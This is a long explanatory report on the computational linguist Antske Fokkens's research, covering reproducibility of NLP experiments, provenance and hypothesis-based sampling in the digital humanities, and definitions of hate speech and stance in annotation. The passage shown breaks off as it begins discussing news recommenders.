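# Antske Fokkens on responsible language technology and the ethics of NLP

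## Who is Antske Fokkens, and why does she stress transparent methods?

Antske Fokkens is professor of computational linguistics at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). She works on the methods of natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. This report uses "language technology" to mean the same thing. She studies how researchers build and test these systems, and what they may conclude from the results. The best-known of these systems are now large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text and are then usually trained further to follow instructions.

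Her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Empirical Research for Linguistically Motivated Precision Grammars* (2014), dealt with grammars that a computer can use to work out the exact structure of a sentence. Hans Uszkoreit and Emily Bender supervised it, and Saarland University in Germany awarded the degree. Anyone who writes such a grammar runs into constructions that two sets of rules describe equally well. The writer has to choose one set, often without good evidence, and because rules interact, that choice affects the options for later additions. Fokkens proposed storing the rival analyses together in a "metagrammar" until there is enough evidence to choose. She tested this on German auxiliary verbs and word order.

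She joined the VU in 2012, before the thesis appeared. Much of her early work there concerned NLP for historians, mainly in a project called BiographyNet. According to the biography that The Portobello Bookshop prints with a book she co-edited, she has held a University Research Chair on the methods of computational linguistics since 2021, and was also an associate professor at the technical university in Eindhoven at the time of the book. VU Amsterdam lists her as vice dean of research in the humanities.

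She gave her inaugural lecture on 20 October 2023. VU Amsterdam's announcement, *Inaugural lecture by prof.dr. A.S. Fokkens*, lists the title as "Computational Linguistics Methods Anno 2023", followed by a Dutch line that translates as "What we need to learn now that (almost) everyone uses language models". The announcement has no summary, and the title alone isn't enough to tell what she argued.

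### Patterns that a social scientist can read

In her research profile at VU Amsterdam, Fokkens names two current topics. The first is the subtle ways in which people express a perspective, for example whether media talk differently about an event when the people involved have a certain ethnic background. This led her to the second topic, which is what information language models hold internally and how they use it.

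In 2017 she pursued that question in news coverage of Muslims. According to VU Amsterdam's *Discriminatory Micro-portraits of Muslims in Political Coverage*, she worked with the communication scientists Nel Ruigrok and Wouter van Atteveldt and with Sarah Gagestein, an expert on language framing. They used microportrait extraction, a method Fokkens had developed, and in 2018 she and her colleagues published a study of Muslim stereotyping based on it. A microportrait is the impression that a single text gives of a person or group. The program collects the labels a text uses for someone, the properties it attaches to them and the part they play in events. For the invented sentence "The young imam refused to answer his furious neighbours", the imam's portrait would contain the label "imam", the property "young" and the role of someone who refuses. With thousands of such portraits, a researcher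 can count which properties and roles are attached to Muslims and compare them with those of other groups.

Many text classifiers return only a category or a score, so a communication scientist who disagrees with the result has little to check. A microportrait consists of words and roles that she can look up in the article. This is what Fokkens means in her profile by "transparent patterns": historians and social scientists can read the labels directly. They still have to decide whether a pattern amounts to a stereotype, and a program that misidentifies who did what to whom will produce a portrait that is readable but wrong. The 2018 study described its results as preliminary. Kluska (2023) later rebuilt the method for Polish in *Adapting Microportrait Extraction for Queer Stereotype Identification in Polish Online News*, a master's thesis that Fokkens supervised with Pia Sommerauer.

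Fokkens pursued the same interest in *Creating a More Transparent Internet* (2022), a collection she edited with Piek Vossen, also a professor of computational linguistics at the VU. The book covers social media communities that each have their own view of the world, and how technology might help people find those views and relate their competing claims.

### How researchers score a system

Researchers usually test a language tool by comparing its output with the work of people. Annotation is the labelling of text by people, and the gold label is the human label that counts as correct in a test. Suppose annotators mark 100 personal names in a set of articles, and a program returns 80 names, of which 60 are correct. Its precision, the share of the names it returned that are correct, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the real names that it found, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Papers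 often combine the two into an F-score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67 here on a scale of 100.

Such figures look exact, and NLP researchers use them to decide which method is best. Fokkens came to argue for openness after seeing how much these figures can depend on choices that nobody wrote down.

### Two experiments that would not repeat

*Offspring from Reproduction Problems* (2013), by Antske Fokkens, Marieke van Erp, Marten Postma, Ted Pedersen, Piek Vossen and Nuno Freire, describes two attempts to repeat published results. Pedersen and Freire had worked on the original experiments, so the team included the people best placed to explain the differences in results.

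The first case concerned WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, which several formulas use to calculate how closely two words are related. To see which formula comes closest to human judgement, researchers use each one to rank a list of word pairs and compare the result with a ranking by people. They usually measure the agreement with Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n word pairs without ties, where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Pedersen had published such comparisons in 2006 (with Siddharth Patwardhan) and 2010, using a classic list of 30 pairs. Researchers on a Dutch project wanted to do something similar and first tried to repeat the English results. They used the same versions of the software and of WordNet but got different numbers.

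Fokkens, who had no part in that first attempt, wrote a new script. She and Pedersen then compared scores pair by pair. They found that for words that can be both noun and verb, the first attempt had counted only the noun senses, while Pedersen had counted all of them. Both choices are reasonable. A bug in the second attempt hid the effect of this difference for a while, so the team wrongly concluded that it did not matter. There were also two sets of human scores for the same 30 pairs, one from 1965 and one from 1991, which were similar but not identical. The original code for rho gave tied pairs the lowest rank number instead of the average, which lowered the result for any formula that produced many ties. Some formulas also had their own settings. The team could trace the choice of human scores and the handling of ties only because Pedersen still had the score for each word pair, and they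 doubted that they could have replicated his results without it.

They went on to vary the choices on purpose, adding the full list of 65 pairs from which the 30 came.

| Choice | Largest change in Spearman's rho | How often a formula's rank changed |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet and software version | 0.44 | 223 of 252 cases |
| Gold standard | 0.24 | 359 of 504 cases |
| Nouns only, or other word classes too | 0.09 | 208 of 504 cases |
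| Settings of the formula | 0.08 | 37 of 90 cases |

Spearman's rho for one formula ranged from 0.48 to 0.92, and another formula could rank anywhere from first to eighth. These are extremes, and Fokkens and colleagues say that most differences stayed below 0.10. But such studies are meant to find which formula works best, and the answer changed with details that papers often left out. They also report swings of up to 0.60 in a second measure, Kendall's tau, but those deserve less weight. Tau normally counts how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order, whereas they describe it as counting items with exactly the right rank. They also prefer rho.

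The second case, which went worse, involved named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. In 2012 Freire and two colleagues reported good results on cultural heritage records with little training data, by giving the system outside knowledge such as databases of known persons and places. Van Erp wanted to use the approach, but the code could not be shared, so she rebuilt the system from the published description, with advice from Freire. Her version had an overall F-score of 49.45, compared with 69 for the original. Precision fell from 91% to 73%. Recall fell from 55% to 37%, which means her version found roughly 430 of the 1,159 names in the data instead of 640.

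The team never established the cause, but they found many possible ones. Someone who rebuilds such a system has to decide how to split the text into words, what to do with stray punctuation, how many decimals to keep and which version of each name database to load. Preparing one of those databases took 30 hours per run, so the team could not try every combination. Removing punctuation and other non-alphanumeric characters lowered the F-score by 15 points. How the team divided the data also affected the scores. The experiment used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the system trains on nine tenths of the data and is tested on the remaining tenth, until each tenth has been used for testing. Scores on the ten parts varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 25 points. When the team assigned sentences to the parts individually instead of keeping each record together, the F-score rose from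 49.45 to 58.02, probably because sentences from the same record then appeared in both the training and test data.

Even the main idea of the 2012 work became uncertain. Removing the outside knowledge from the rebuilt system lowered the score by only about two points, and a standard Stanford name recogniser trained only on the words came very close to the original figures.

### What the authors asked for

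Fokkens and colleagues grouped the causes of such problems into five categories: data preprocessing, experimental setup, versions of software and resources, system output, and variation within the system, such as random tie-breaking. They asked researchers to share their data and code, along with the exact preprocessing steps, a description of the setup, version numbers, and the system's output, including output from intermediate steps. They thought that even code with bugs was better than none.

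The computer scientist Chris Drummond had argued in 2009 that running the same system again under the same conditions is of no interest because it yields no new insight. Fokkens and her five co-authors replied that it checks earlier work, saves others from building everything from scratch, and gives people who rebuild a method something to compare with. Their stronger argument is that a record set by a few points may owe nothing to the new method if a different split of the data moves results by more than that. Researchers therefore need to know how far results normally vary before they use them to rank methods. The authors admitted that their two cases do not represent the whole of NLP. They also recognized that such checks take time and earn little credit, and suggested that conferences set up special tracks for reproduction studies.

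Fokkens and her colleagues knew that openness alone did not solve the problem. In *Reproducibility of NLP Research*, van Erp (2013) wrote that reproduction remained difficult even with clear descriptions and available code and data, and she invited colleagues to discuss the matter with her and Fokkens at that summer's conference.

NLP conferences now ask for much of what the 2013 paper recommended. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the field's main conferences, requires a limitations section and recognises reproduction studies as a type of contribution. It encourages but does not require authors to submit code and data. Authors must also complete a Responsible NLP checklist, with questions about preprocessing, data splits, package versions and whether a score comes from one run or several. These questions cover four of the paper's five headings, but none asks for the intermediate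 output that solved the WordNet puzzle. The checklist lists three other documents as its main sources, so the overlap doesn't prove that the 2013 paper influenced it.

Since December 2024, a paper can be rejected without review for a poorly completed checklist, and since the EMNLP 2025 conference the answers have appeared with accepted papers. This allowed Jinnath and Zhao (2026) to examine 73,922 answers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* Authors who answer "no" to a question have to explain why, and 44.9% of those explanations were poor, often very brief or empty. In 6% of the checklists, the answers contradicted each other. Better reporting may not be enough. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), on computational social science, points to case studies in which reproduction remained hard even with the code and data available. Van Erp had written much the same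 thirteen years earlier.

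## When can scholars rely on text analysis that makes mistakes?

Even a fully documented tool makes mistakes, and a historian who uses it has to decide whether they matter. Fokkens has worked on this problem with several groups of co-authors since at least 2014. They argue that the number of errors matters less than whether the errors interfere with the hypothesis the historian is testing. Depending on the hypothesis, a tool that is almost always right can still ruin a study, and a much cruder one may be good enough.

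### BiographyNet and the provenance of facts

The argument came out of BiographyNet, a project from 2012 to 2016 that brought together historians, computational linguists and computer scientists. They worked with the Biography Portal of the Netherlands, which holds about 125,000 short biographies of some 76,000 people, drawn from dictionaries going back to the eighteenth century. The team needed two weeks to collect and chart the careers of just 71 governors-general of the Dutch East Indies by hand. A program can extract people, places, dates and events from the text much faster and store them as data.

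In *BiographyNet* (2014), Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues warned that such programs can introduce a bias that affects the hypothesis a scholar is testing. They argued that historians must therefore see the provenance of extracted information, meaning where it came from and which steps, human or automatic, produced it. A 2018 overview by Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues, also titled *BiographyNet*, describes how the project links each extracted fact to the exact words behind it and to a record of the programs involved. A historian who doubts a birth date can open the original passage, see what other dictionaries give, and check whether the date came from the portal's own metadata or from a program. Programmers get a more detailed record, down to the version of the code, so that they can rebuild the dataset, which is close to what the 2013 replication paper recommended. The screens for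 historians were still prototypes when the team wrote the overview.

Provenance helps a historian check individual facts, but it does not show whether there is a systematic error across thousands of them. The overview gives the example of a program that interprets place names by always picking the place in or nearest to the Netherlands. The program will nearly always be right, because the portal covers people who were Dutch or lived in the Netherlands for a long time. A historian who asks where officials in The Hague came from can ignore the few errors, but a historian of the overseas territories can't, because colonists named many places there after towns at home and the program will locate all of them in Europe.

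Low accuracy can also be harmless. To find out whom the dictionaries mention most often, ter Braake and Fokkens used a simple pattern search that counted anything resembling a name. Its precision was poor, but a historian could easily spot and discard the false names. A name recogniser would have given a cleaner list but might have missed some people.

### Old sources and modern models

Fokkens and Eleanor Smith updated the argument in "Large Language Models and Text Analysis for the Digital Humanities", a chapter in *Flows & Frictions* (2026), edited by Daniel Brodén and Lina Samuelsson. Research in the digital humanities applies computational methods to historical, literary and other humanities sources. Fokkens and Smith explain that language models have made this work easier because they learn a lot about words from the contexts in which they occur, and then need fewer labelled examples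 for a new task. But most of those contexts are recent, and the sentiment of a sentence can reverse within twenty years. Most people would probably have taken "the phone is quite big" as a complaint in 2004 and as praise in 2024. Scholars therefore need to check a model's reading of an eighteenth-century text.

Old sources cause other problems too. They have archaic spellings, and some dictionaries use abbreviations found nowhere else. Letters refer to people and events that only the rest of the correspondence explains. Fokkens and Smith use GPT-3, a model from 2020, to show how modern and generic the training text is. The example is now old, but their practical advice does not depend on it. A good score on a standard test is weak evidence of how well a tool will work on church records, so they advise scholars to try several tools on a small part of their own material and look at the kinds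 of error each one makes.

Scholars need labelled text for a proper test, and Fokkens and Smith want researchers to publish enough about such text for others to judge it. They recommend a data statement, which describes where the texts came from and who the annotators were. The idea comes from Batya Friedman and Emily Bender, who had co-supervised Fokkens's thesis. Researchers should also report how often the annotators agreed and release each annotator's labels as well as the final gold labels. The gold labels alone don't show annotators' doubts, but the individual labels let a later user find the passages on which annotators disagreed. The data statement may then tell her whether they were trained to read eighteenth-century Dutch. On subjective tasks, where people can reasonably disagree, the individual labels also preserve minority readings.

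Fokkens and Smith think that humanists are well prepared for this work because they practice source criticism, which means asking who made a document, when and why before relying on it. They suggest treating a tool's output as a new source and checking its assumptions, context, accuracy and relevance. The BiographyNet team already read the dictionaries this way. In one of the largest, only 2.1% of the biographies are of women and a huge number are of Protestant clergymen, but historians can still use it as long as they know that. Historians can also study a dictionary's editors and explain their choices, but they usually can't see how a commercial LLM was made, so they have to find its biases by testing it.

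### Sampling around the hypothesis

Some uses need little testing. If a scholar only wants a tool to suggest interesting documents, its errors do no harm as long as it finds some. Comparing texts is riskier, because if the tool works better on some texts than on others, that can be mistaken for a difference between the texts themselves. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes a related distinction between random errors, which have no consistent direction, and systematic errors, which skew the labels in a particular direction.

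Fokkens and her co-authors propose hypothesis-based sampling, which means testing the tool on separate samples for each group or period that the hypothesis compares. In outline, a researcher would:

1. List what the hypothesis compares, for example an older and a newer dictionary.
2. Take a sample of text from each.
3. Ask people to label the samples.
4. Calculate precision and recall for each sample separately.
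5. Keep the comparison if the errors are similar, and otherwise adjust the counts or look for a better tool.

The 2018 overview describes a slightly different version, using the example hypothesis that one dictionary is more subjective than another. The researcher takes some texts that support the hypothesis, some that suggest the opposite and some that show no difference, then checks whether human readers reach the same conclusions as the tool. In both versions, the sample has to cover each side of the comparison.

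In an invented example, two dictionaries, one from 1850 and one from 1950, each mention 100 women. A name recogniser makes no false finds, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 60% on the old dictionary and 90% on the new one. It finds 60 women in the first and 90 in the second, and a historian wrongly concludes that mentions of women rose by half. A single test on both dictionaries together would give a recall of 75% and would not show this difference. Separate tests would show it and also allow a correction. The real number is roughly the number found × precision / recall, which gives 60 × 1 / 0.6 = 100 for the old dictionary and 90 × 1 / 0.9 = 100 for the new one.

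The same errors may not affect the answer to a different question. Suppose that each dictionary also mentions 900 men, and that recall for men is also 60% and 90%. The tool then finds 540 men in the old dictionary and 810 in the new one. Women make up 10% of the mentions it finds in each, which is correct. Fokkens and Smith make this point about the balance between men and women. They also note that a historian who counts individual women rather than mentions only needs the tool to find each woman once. But if the tool misses an unusual name every time it appears, that woman is never counted.

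They present the study of women in biographies as a hypothetical scenario. But in a 2024 comparison by Angel Daza and Fokkens, three modern name recognisers often found different numbers of people in the same biographies.

Their second example concerns sentiment in the news. In 2021 Wouter van Atteveldt and colleagues published results for several machine-learning models on Dutch economic headlines. The three that Fokkens and Smith discuss missed positive headlines more often than negative ones, so they would make an evenly balanced set of headlines look more negative than it is. Fokkens and Smith then draw a hypothetical graph over time. In the true data, positive words are more common at first and negative words become more common later. The tool's graph has the same general shape, but the lines cross too early. A researcher who only asks whether the news became more negative would still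 get the right answer. But if she believes that the tone changed after a rise in unemployment, the false crossing could fall exactly where she expects it and wrongly confirm her belief. Fokkens and Smith consider this more dangerous than a surprising result, because people tend to check surprises and accept what they hoped to find.

### Measuring fragmentation in the news

Intrinsic evaluation compares a tool's output with gold labels. Extrinsic evaluation tests how the tool's errors affect the answer to the question it is used for. The BiographyNet team planned to do both and drew up 25 historical questions for the extrinsic part, but the evaluation was still under way when the overview was written. The chapter's third example is a finished experiment that used both kinds of test.

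In *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations*, Polimeno, Reuver, Vrijenhoek and Fokkens (2023) studied how to measure whether a news recommender shows different readers different stories. A program first groups articles into clusters that should each cover one event. It then compares the lists of events for every pair of readers and averages the results. A score of 0 means everyone sees the same events, and 1 means no two readers see the same event.

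The intrinsic test used 1,031 articles about seven events. The most accurate method scored 0.921 for homogeneity (whether each cluster covers only one event) and 0.844 for completeness (whether each event stays in one cluster). Its combined score was 0.881, compared with 0.773 for the runner-up. For the extrinsic test, the team simulated 1,000 readers with seven articles each, in three scenarios whose true fragmentation they could calculate from the gold labels.

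| Simulated readers | True score | Most accurate method | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the same events | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| A mixture of habits | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Separate groups with separate events | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The most accurate method did well on the fragmented readers but gave a score of 0.31 where there was no fragmentation. It had produced nine clusters for seven events, and when a program splits one event into two clusters, people who read about the same event seem to have read about different ones. Polimeno and colleagues therefore advise that researchers may call one group of readers more fragmented than another, but should not call a group's fragmentation low because its score is low. The size of a difference between scores is also unreliable. The method measured a gap of 0.33 between the first two scenarios, where the true gap is 0.58.

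Polimeno and colleagues' most accurate method separated low from high fragmentation slightly less well than the runner-up, with a gap of 0.56 against 0.58, although they describe it as the best at this too. The difference is too small to make the runner-up the better tool, and the runner-up had only five clusters, which tends to lower every score. But the most accurate method's large lead in the intrinsic test disappeared in the extrinsic one, which supports running both. The readers were simulated and the articles were all in American English, so the test does not show how well the method works with a real recommender.

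### Small models or large ones?

Fokkens and Smith think that smaller or older tools are sometimes the better choice for humanities data. One option is a feature-based classifier, which uses only the features people choose for it, such as particular words or grammatical roles. These classifiers can work well on small datasets, their decisions are easier to inspect, and historians can help to choose the features. Another option is to fine-tune an encoder such as BERT, a fairly small language model that turns text into numerical representations, by training it further on labelled examples. Citing studies from 2023 and 2024, they write that for several classification tasks fine-tuning still works better than giving instructions to an LLM, and that it uses less energy.

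In the same book, the sociologist Anton Törnberg expects more of LLMs. He describes them as a third generation of NLP that can recognise framing, metaphor and ideology and begins to take part in interpretation. He cites a study by Petter Törnberg in which GPT-4 identified the political affiliation of parliamentarians from their tweets with an accuracy of 0.934, better than human coders and conventional models. He is now using LLMs to help code about 380,000 Swedish parliamentary speeches from 1994 to 2024.

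The two chapters are less opposed than they seem. Tweets and recent speeches resemble the text LLMs learned from, whereas Fokkens and Smith worry about sources that don't. Törnberg also warns about opacity, bias and confident errors, and says that older methods sometimes suit a project better. An accuracy of 0.934 doesn't show whether the remaining errors fall evenly across the parties, which would be Fokkens's question.

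Newer comparisons on historical text are mixed. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs given instructions and few or no examples did worse than models trained on labelled historical data. The studies reviewed in *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) found that LLMs could generally recognise people and places but were weak on bibliographic references and rare names. But in *CzechTopic* (2026), the best LLM beat the best fine-tuned encoder at marking the words in historical Czech documents that belong to a topic, with an F-score of 61.1 against 48.3. Human annotators scored 68.7. In *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora* (2026), a generative model also beat the encoders on the works of Voltaire, but this is weaker evidence against Fokkens and Smith because the researchers trained only the encoders' final layer, and the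 generative model was itself fine-tuned and of similar size.

The strongest result for small models is in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), where fine-tuned models with three billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 and a Claude model by more than 25 points at extracting relations from literary texts. Part of that gap came from formatting rather than reading, since 10 to 13% of the large models' answers did not fit the required format.

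On modern text, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models did better than far larger ones at a political science task, but its commercial models included Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, which are not the strongest in their families. The choice of commercial model can change the result. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), the best encoder scored 0.831 on social media posts, above GPT-5.6-luna at 0.806 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Small models have a clearer advantage in cost. For commercial text classification with fixed labels, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found fine-tuned encoders at least as accurate as LLMs at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost.

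Fokkens and Smith's preference is therefore best supported when the categories are fixed and there are enough labelled examples. It is not a safe general rule, even for historical text. These results also mostly concern small neural models, so they provide little evidence about feature-based classifiers. The best argument for those classifiers is still that people can inspect them.

### What the checking costs

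A model's average score is not enough to show whether scholars can rely on it. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that LLMs err in different directions, so a researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse the conclusion without noticing. It also argues that a model with a slightly lower score can be the better scientific choice if it preserves the proportions under study.

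In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 LLMs and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The risk of error was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, and a model's accuracy explained only a small part of it. Newer models may do better, but this is the best evidence so far that high accuracy does not guarantee a sound conclusion.

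Hypothesis-based sampling takes a lot of work because it needs human labels for every group in the comparison. Fokkens and Smith do not say how large the samples should be. By a rough estimate, 100 real names per sample give a margin of error of about 10 points around a recall of 60% and 6 points around 90%, which is small enough to expose the false rise in the invented example. To tell 85% from 90% reliably, a researcher would need nearly 700 names per sample, and comparing men and women across five periods takes ten samples. Annotators also have to read the texts in full to find the names that the tool missed.

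*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) points out a circular problem, since many researchers turn to LLMs because they lack the good human labels needed to check them. Karjus (2026), who is more enthusiastic about LLMs, suggests ways to reduce the checking in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*. A small set of expert labels may be enough, and testing some variables can sometimes make it unnecessary to test similar ones. He considers a study with unvalidated labels less well established, but not necessarily invalid. But he too wants a separate check when a study compares periods, languages or genres, the case Fokkens and Smith have in mind.

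Baumann and colleagues found that using only 100 human labels and no LLM labels kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but in some cases the share of real effects missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. Labeling a large sample by hand therefore makes most sense when a claim rests on a modest difference between groups. A large difference needs a smaller sample, and a search for interesting documents may need none. In their BiographyNet overview, Fokkens and colleagues accepted that no project can test its tools for every question a historian might ask. They hoped to show historians how to design such tests themselves, though historians would then also have to find annotators.

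## Who should decide what a language tool detects or promotes?

Testing a tool against human labels only works if people agree on what the labels mean. Most people can agree on what counts as a personal name, but they disagree about what counts as hate speech, and a news site can't use gold labels to determine which article a citizen ought to read next. Fokkens and several groups of co-authors have worked on both problems. They hold that the makers of a tool should first settle what it is for, with help from fields such as law, political theory and communication science, and then define what it should detect or promote. She is not the first author of any of these papers, so they present positions she shares rather than ones she has set out alone.

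### Five choices behind a definition

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) leaves the definition of hate speech to whoever needs one and lists five choices that person has to make. The team included Ivar Vermeulen, a communication scientist, and Marloes van Noorloos, a criminal law scholar.

1. **Target groups.** Belgian law protects people on the basis of their language, for example, and Dutch law does not.
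2. **Dominance.** A definition can include attacks on groups that society favours, exclude them, or include only the worst, such as calls for violence.
3. **The speaker.** People who reclaim a slur for their own group may be exempt, and a chief executive's remark about female engineers can do more harm than a stranger's.
4. **The reference to the group.** The text must contain a stereotype, a slur or a group characteristic, which can simply be the group's name. "They should lock you up!" is a threat, but it only becomes hate speech when something links it to the victim's group.
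5. **The possible consequences.** Most definitions cover incitement to violence and hatred. Some add discrimination or insults to a group.

Khurana and her co-authors work out one definition of hate speech from Dutch criminal law as it stood in March 2022. Under that definition, an annotator would label a hypothetical post such as "Women are hopeless at parking" as "not hate speech". The post names a group protected by the definition, but it doesn't call for violence, hatred or discrimination. At most it insults women, and the definition counts group insults for every listed characteristic except gender. A discussion forum that wants to keep its members comfortable might instead count insults to any non-dominant group, and its annotators would then label the same post "hate speech". Neither definition would cover the post if it were about men, but the Dutch-law definition could cover it if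 it were about Catholics.

Each label is correct for its purpose. A model trained on the forum's labels would be a poor tool for the police, even if it scored well on the forum's test. Khurana and colleagues call the exception for gender debatable. In their example, annotators only mark possible violations, which judges would then assess.

Applying any definition still requires judgement. If the head of a taxi company wrote the post, it might encourage discrimination against female drivers, which the Dutch-law definition covers. The authors make the same point about an influential critic who says that female comedians aren't funny. They also want the annotators to include members of the targeted groups, who are more likely to notice subtle attacks.

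A project can also leave a choice open on purpose. NLP researchers distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply fixed rules, from descriptive annotation, which records their own views. A researcher who wants to know which groups people regard as possible victims should not give annotators a list of groups. Problems arise when nobody makes the choice consciously. Of the 20 English datasets in the overview, only five had definitions that made clear whether dominant groups count, and none mentioned the speaker. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), by other researchers, uses the criteria to build a definition for a dataset about sexual orientation.

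### Models that don't follow their definition

Even a careful definition does not guarantee how a model will behave. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) propose a three-step check. The researcher first breaks a dataset's definition down into the choices above, noting what it includes, excludes and does not mention. She then trains a model on the dataset and uses simple sentences labelled for each of those aspects to test whether the model follows the definition. Where it doesn't, she searches the training data for a cause.

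For the second step, the team adapted HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short English test cases. They labelled each case by target group, type of reference and possible consequence, so that a user can change the correct answers to match a definition. They also added sentences about men and white people, and others that are vulgar or threatening but not hate speech. The team expected a model to get at least about 80% right on any aspect its definition covers, because the sentences are plain. They then trained two fairly small language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each of six widely used datasets.

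| Dataset | What its definition covers | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset | Most aspects, but not attacks on dominant groups | Did well on most aspects, but flagged attacks on white people |
| TalatHovy | Racism and sexism against minorities | Ignored the excluded groups correctly, but did badly on race and gender |
| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | Many groups, including dominant ones | Missed much of the hate, including hate against men |
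| HateXplain | Many groups, including dominant ones | Missed most hate speech |
| Davidson | Violence, hatred and insults, with no groups named | Did well on violence, but only moderately on hatred and insults |
| Founta | Several named groups, hatred and insults | Did moderately on hatred and insults, with many false alarms |

The training data may explain some of these results. In TalatHovy, only 64 examples contained the word "black", and annotators had marked 11 of those as racist. They had also labelled "A woman must be obedient" as racism. In the Dynamically Generated dataset, 746 examples with the word "white" were labelled as hate and 394 were not. Many examples with the word expressed white superiority, so the models may have learned to associate it with hate. In the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, annotators had labelled as hate one post that called men trash, but had labelled two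 similar posts as harmless.

Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search like this can suggest a cause but can't prove one. Part of the gap also came from the labels. Davidson, Founta and HateXplain have a separate class for offensive or abusive text, and when the team removed it, the models recognised most aspects better. Even so, the results show a risk in choosing a dataset by its definition. Models did no better on another dataset's hate speech when its definition was similar to that of their training data. The model trained on the Dynamically Generated data, a large and balanced set written to be difficult, did best on every other dataset.

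The team left out instruction-following LLMs because their training data is often unknown and because they did not trust the method where errors can hurt people. Many moderators would now consider such a model first. The first two steps would still work, since a moderator could put the definition in the instructions and run the same test sentences. But she usually couldn't search a commercial model's training data for the cause of a failure.

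### When annotators disagree

Researchers usually combine several annotators' answers into one gold label by taking the majority, which treats the minority as mistaken. In *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025), van der Velden, Loecherbach and four colleagues, including Fokkens, tested whether annotators' politics affect their answers. They published their plan in advance, then ran a survey experiment with 2,000 participants in the Netherlands in May 2022 and repeated it with 2,000 in the United States in January 2023.

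Participants read short statements on four issues and said whether the speaker was for, against or neither. The team randomly varied whether people saw a party's name or only "X", and whether the statement took a clear position. "PVV says immigration should be made harder" is clear, while "PVV says many immigrants are coming this way" is vague. The PVV is a Dutch party that opposes immigration. Under a strict definition, the right answer for the vague statement is "no stance" because it contains no position. Under a lenient definition, readers may use what they know about the party.

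Nearly everyone gave the expected answer when the position was clear, and the distance between a participant's own politics and the party's made no real difference. Most people still read a position into a sentence when it was vague. In an exploratory analysis, hiding the party's name reduced the share who did so only slightly, from 85% to 80%.

The abstract says that annotators' ideology or knowledge "can interfere" with their judgement, a stronger claim than most of the results support. The evidence that ideology matters more for vague sentences is mixed, and the results section reports this effect in the Netherlands while the conclusion reports it in the United States. The authors emphasise political knowledge more, but its effect also varied with the country and the definition of a stance. The experiment shows most clearly that vague wording leads people to fill in a position. It doesn't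 settle whether annotators' politics matter in other tasks. *When conservatives see red but liberals feel blue* (2025), which used American images and Dutch text, found that annotators' gender and political identity were both associated with significantly different labels.

van der Velden and colleagues draw a practical conclusion that depends on the purpose of the research. A study of political bias in newspapers makes a claim about the texts, so it may need one strict definition and well-trained annotators. A study of how news affects voters makes a claim about readers. If two groups of voters understand a sentence differently, a single gold label would erase the very thing that the researcher wants to measure.

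### Missing context and differing views

People can disagree about a text because they lack information or because they hold different views. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a text ambiguous when a reader needs more context to know what it means, and polyphonic when several views of it are valid even though the meaning is clear. Its example of polyphony is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though people differ on whether boomers can be victims of hate speech. By this distinction, the PVV's sentence about immigrants is ambiguous because it doesn't reveal what the party wants, while the post about parking is polyphonic. A text can also be both.

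A tool should handle the two cases differently. With an ambiguous text, it should set out the possible meanings or ask for context. More context won't settle a polyphonic one, so there it should show the different views and what they depend on. The authors, including Fokkens, propose seven requirements for models that deal with such texts. A model should:

1. recognise when a text allows more than one valid answer;
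2. recognise whether the text is ambiguous, polyphonic or both;
3. recognise what causes this;
4. predict people's judgements accurately;
5. match how common each judgement is;
6. represent all relevant perspectives, including those of minorities;
7. present them without making the tool unpleasant or confusing to use.

Suppose ten people label the parking post, and three call it hateful. An ordinary test would count a model that answers "harmless" as correct because it agrees with the majority. To meet the fifth requirement, the model would have to give "hateful" a probability of about 30%. If the three were the only women on the panel, a researcher testing the sixth requirement would check whether the model can also reproduce their view.

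The authors examined 64 papers on such models and found that most tested the fourth requirement. None tested the seventh, none explicitly tested the second, and only one explicitly tested the third. These counts are rough, because the search was not exhaustive and usually only one author classified each paper. The requirements are still a proposal, since the authors leave most of the tests to later work. They acknowledge that the last two can conflict, because a user who gets every possible opinion may be overwhelmed. Someone then has to decide which views are useful to her, and the authors doubt that what a user wants is always what she needs.

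### Which news should readers see?

Recommender systems on news sites usually select articles that a reader is likely to click on or spend time with. In *No NLP Task Should be an Island*, Reuver, Fokkens and Verberne (2021) argue that a news recommender should start from an account of what democracy needs. Reuver has said the paper came out of the first six months of her PhD, with Fokkens and Suzan Verberne as her advisors.

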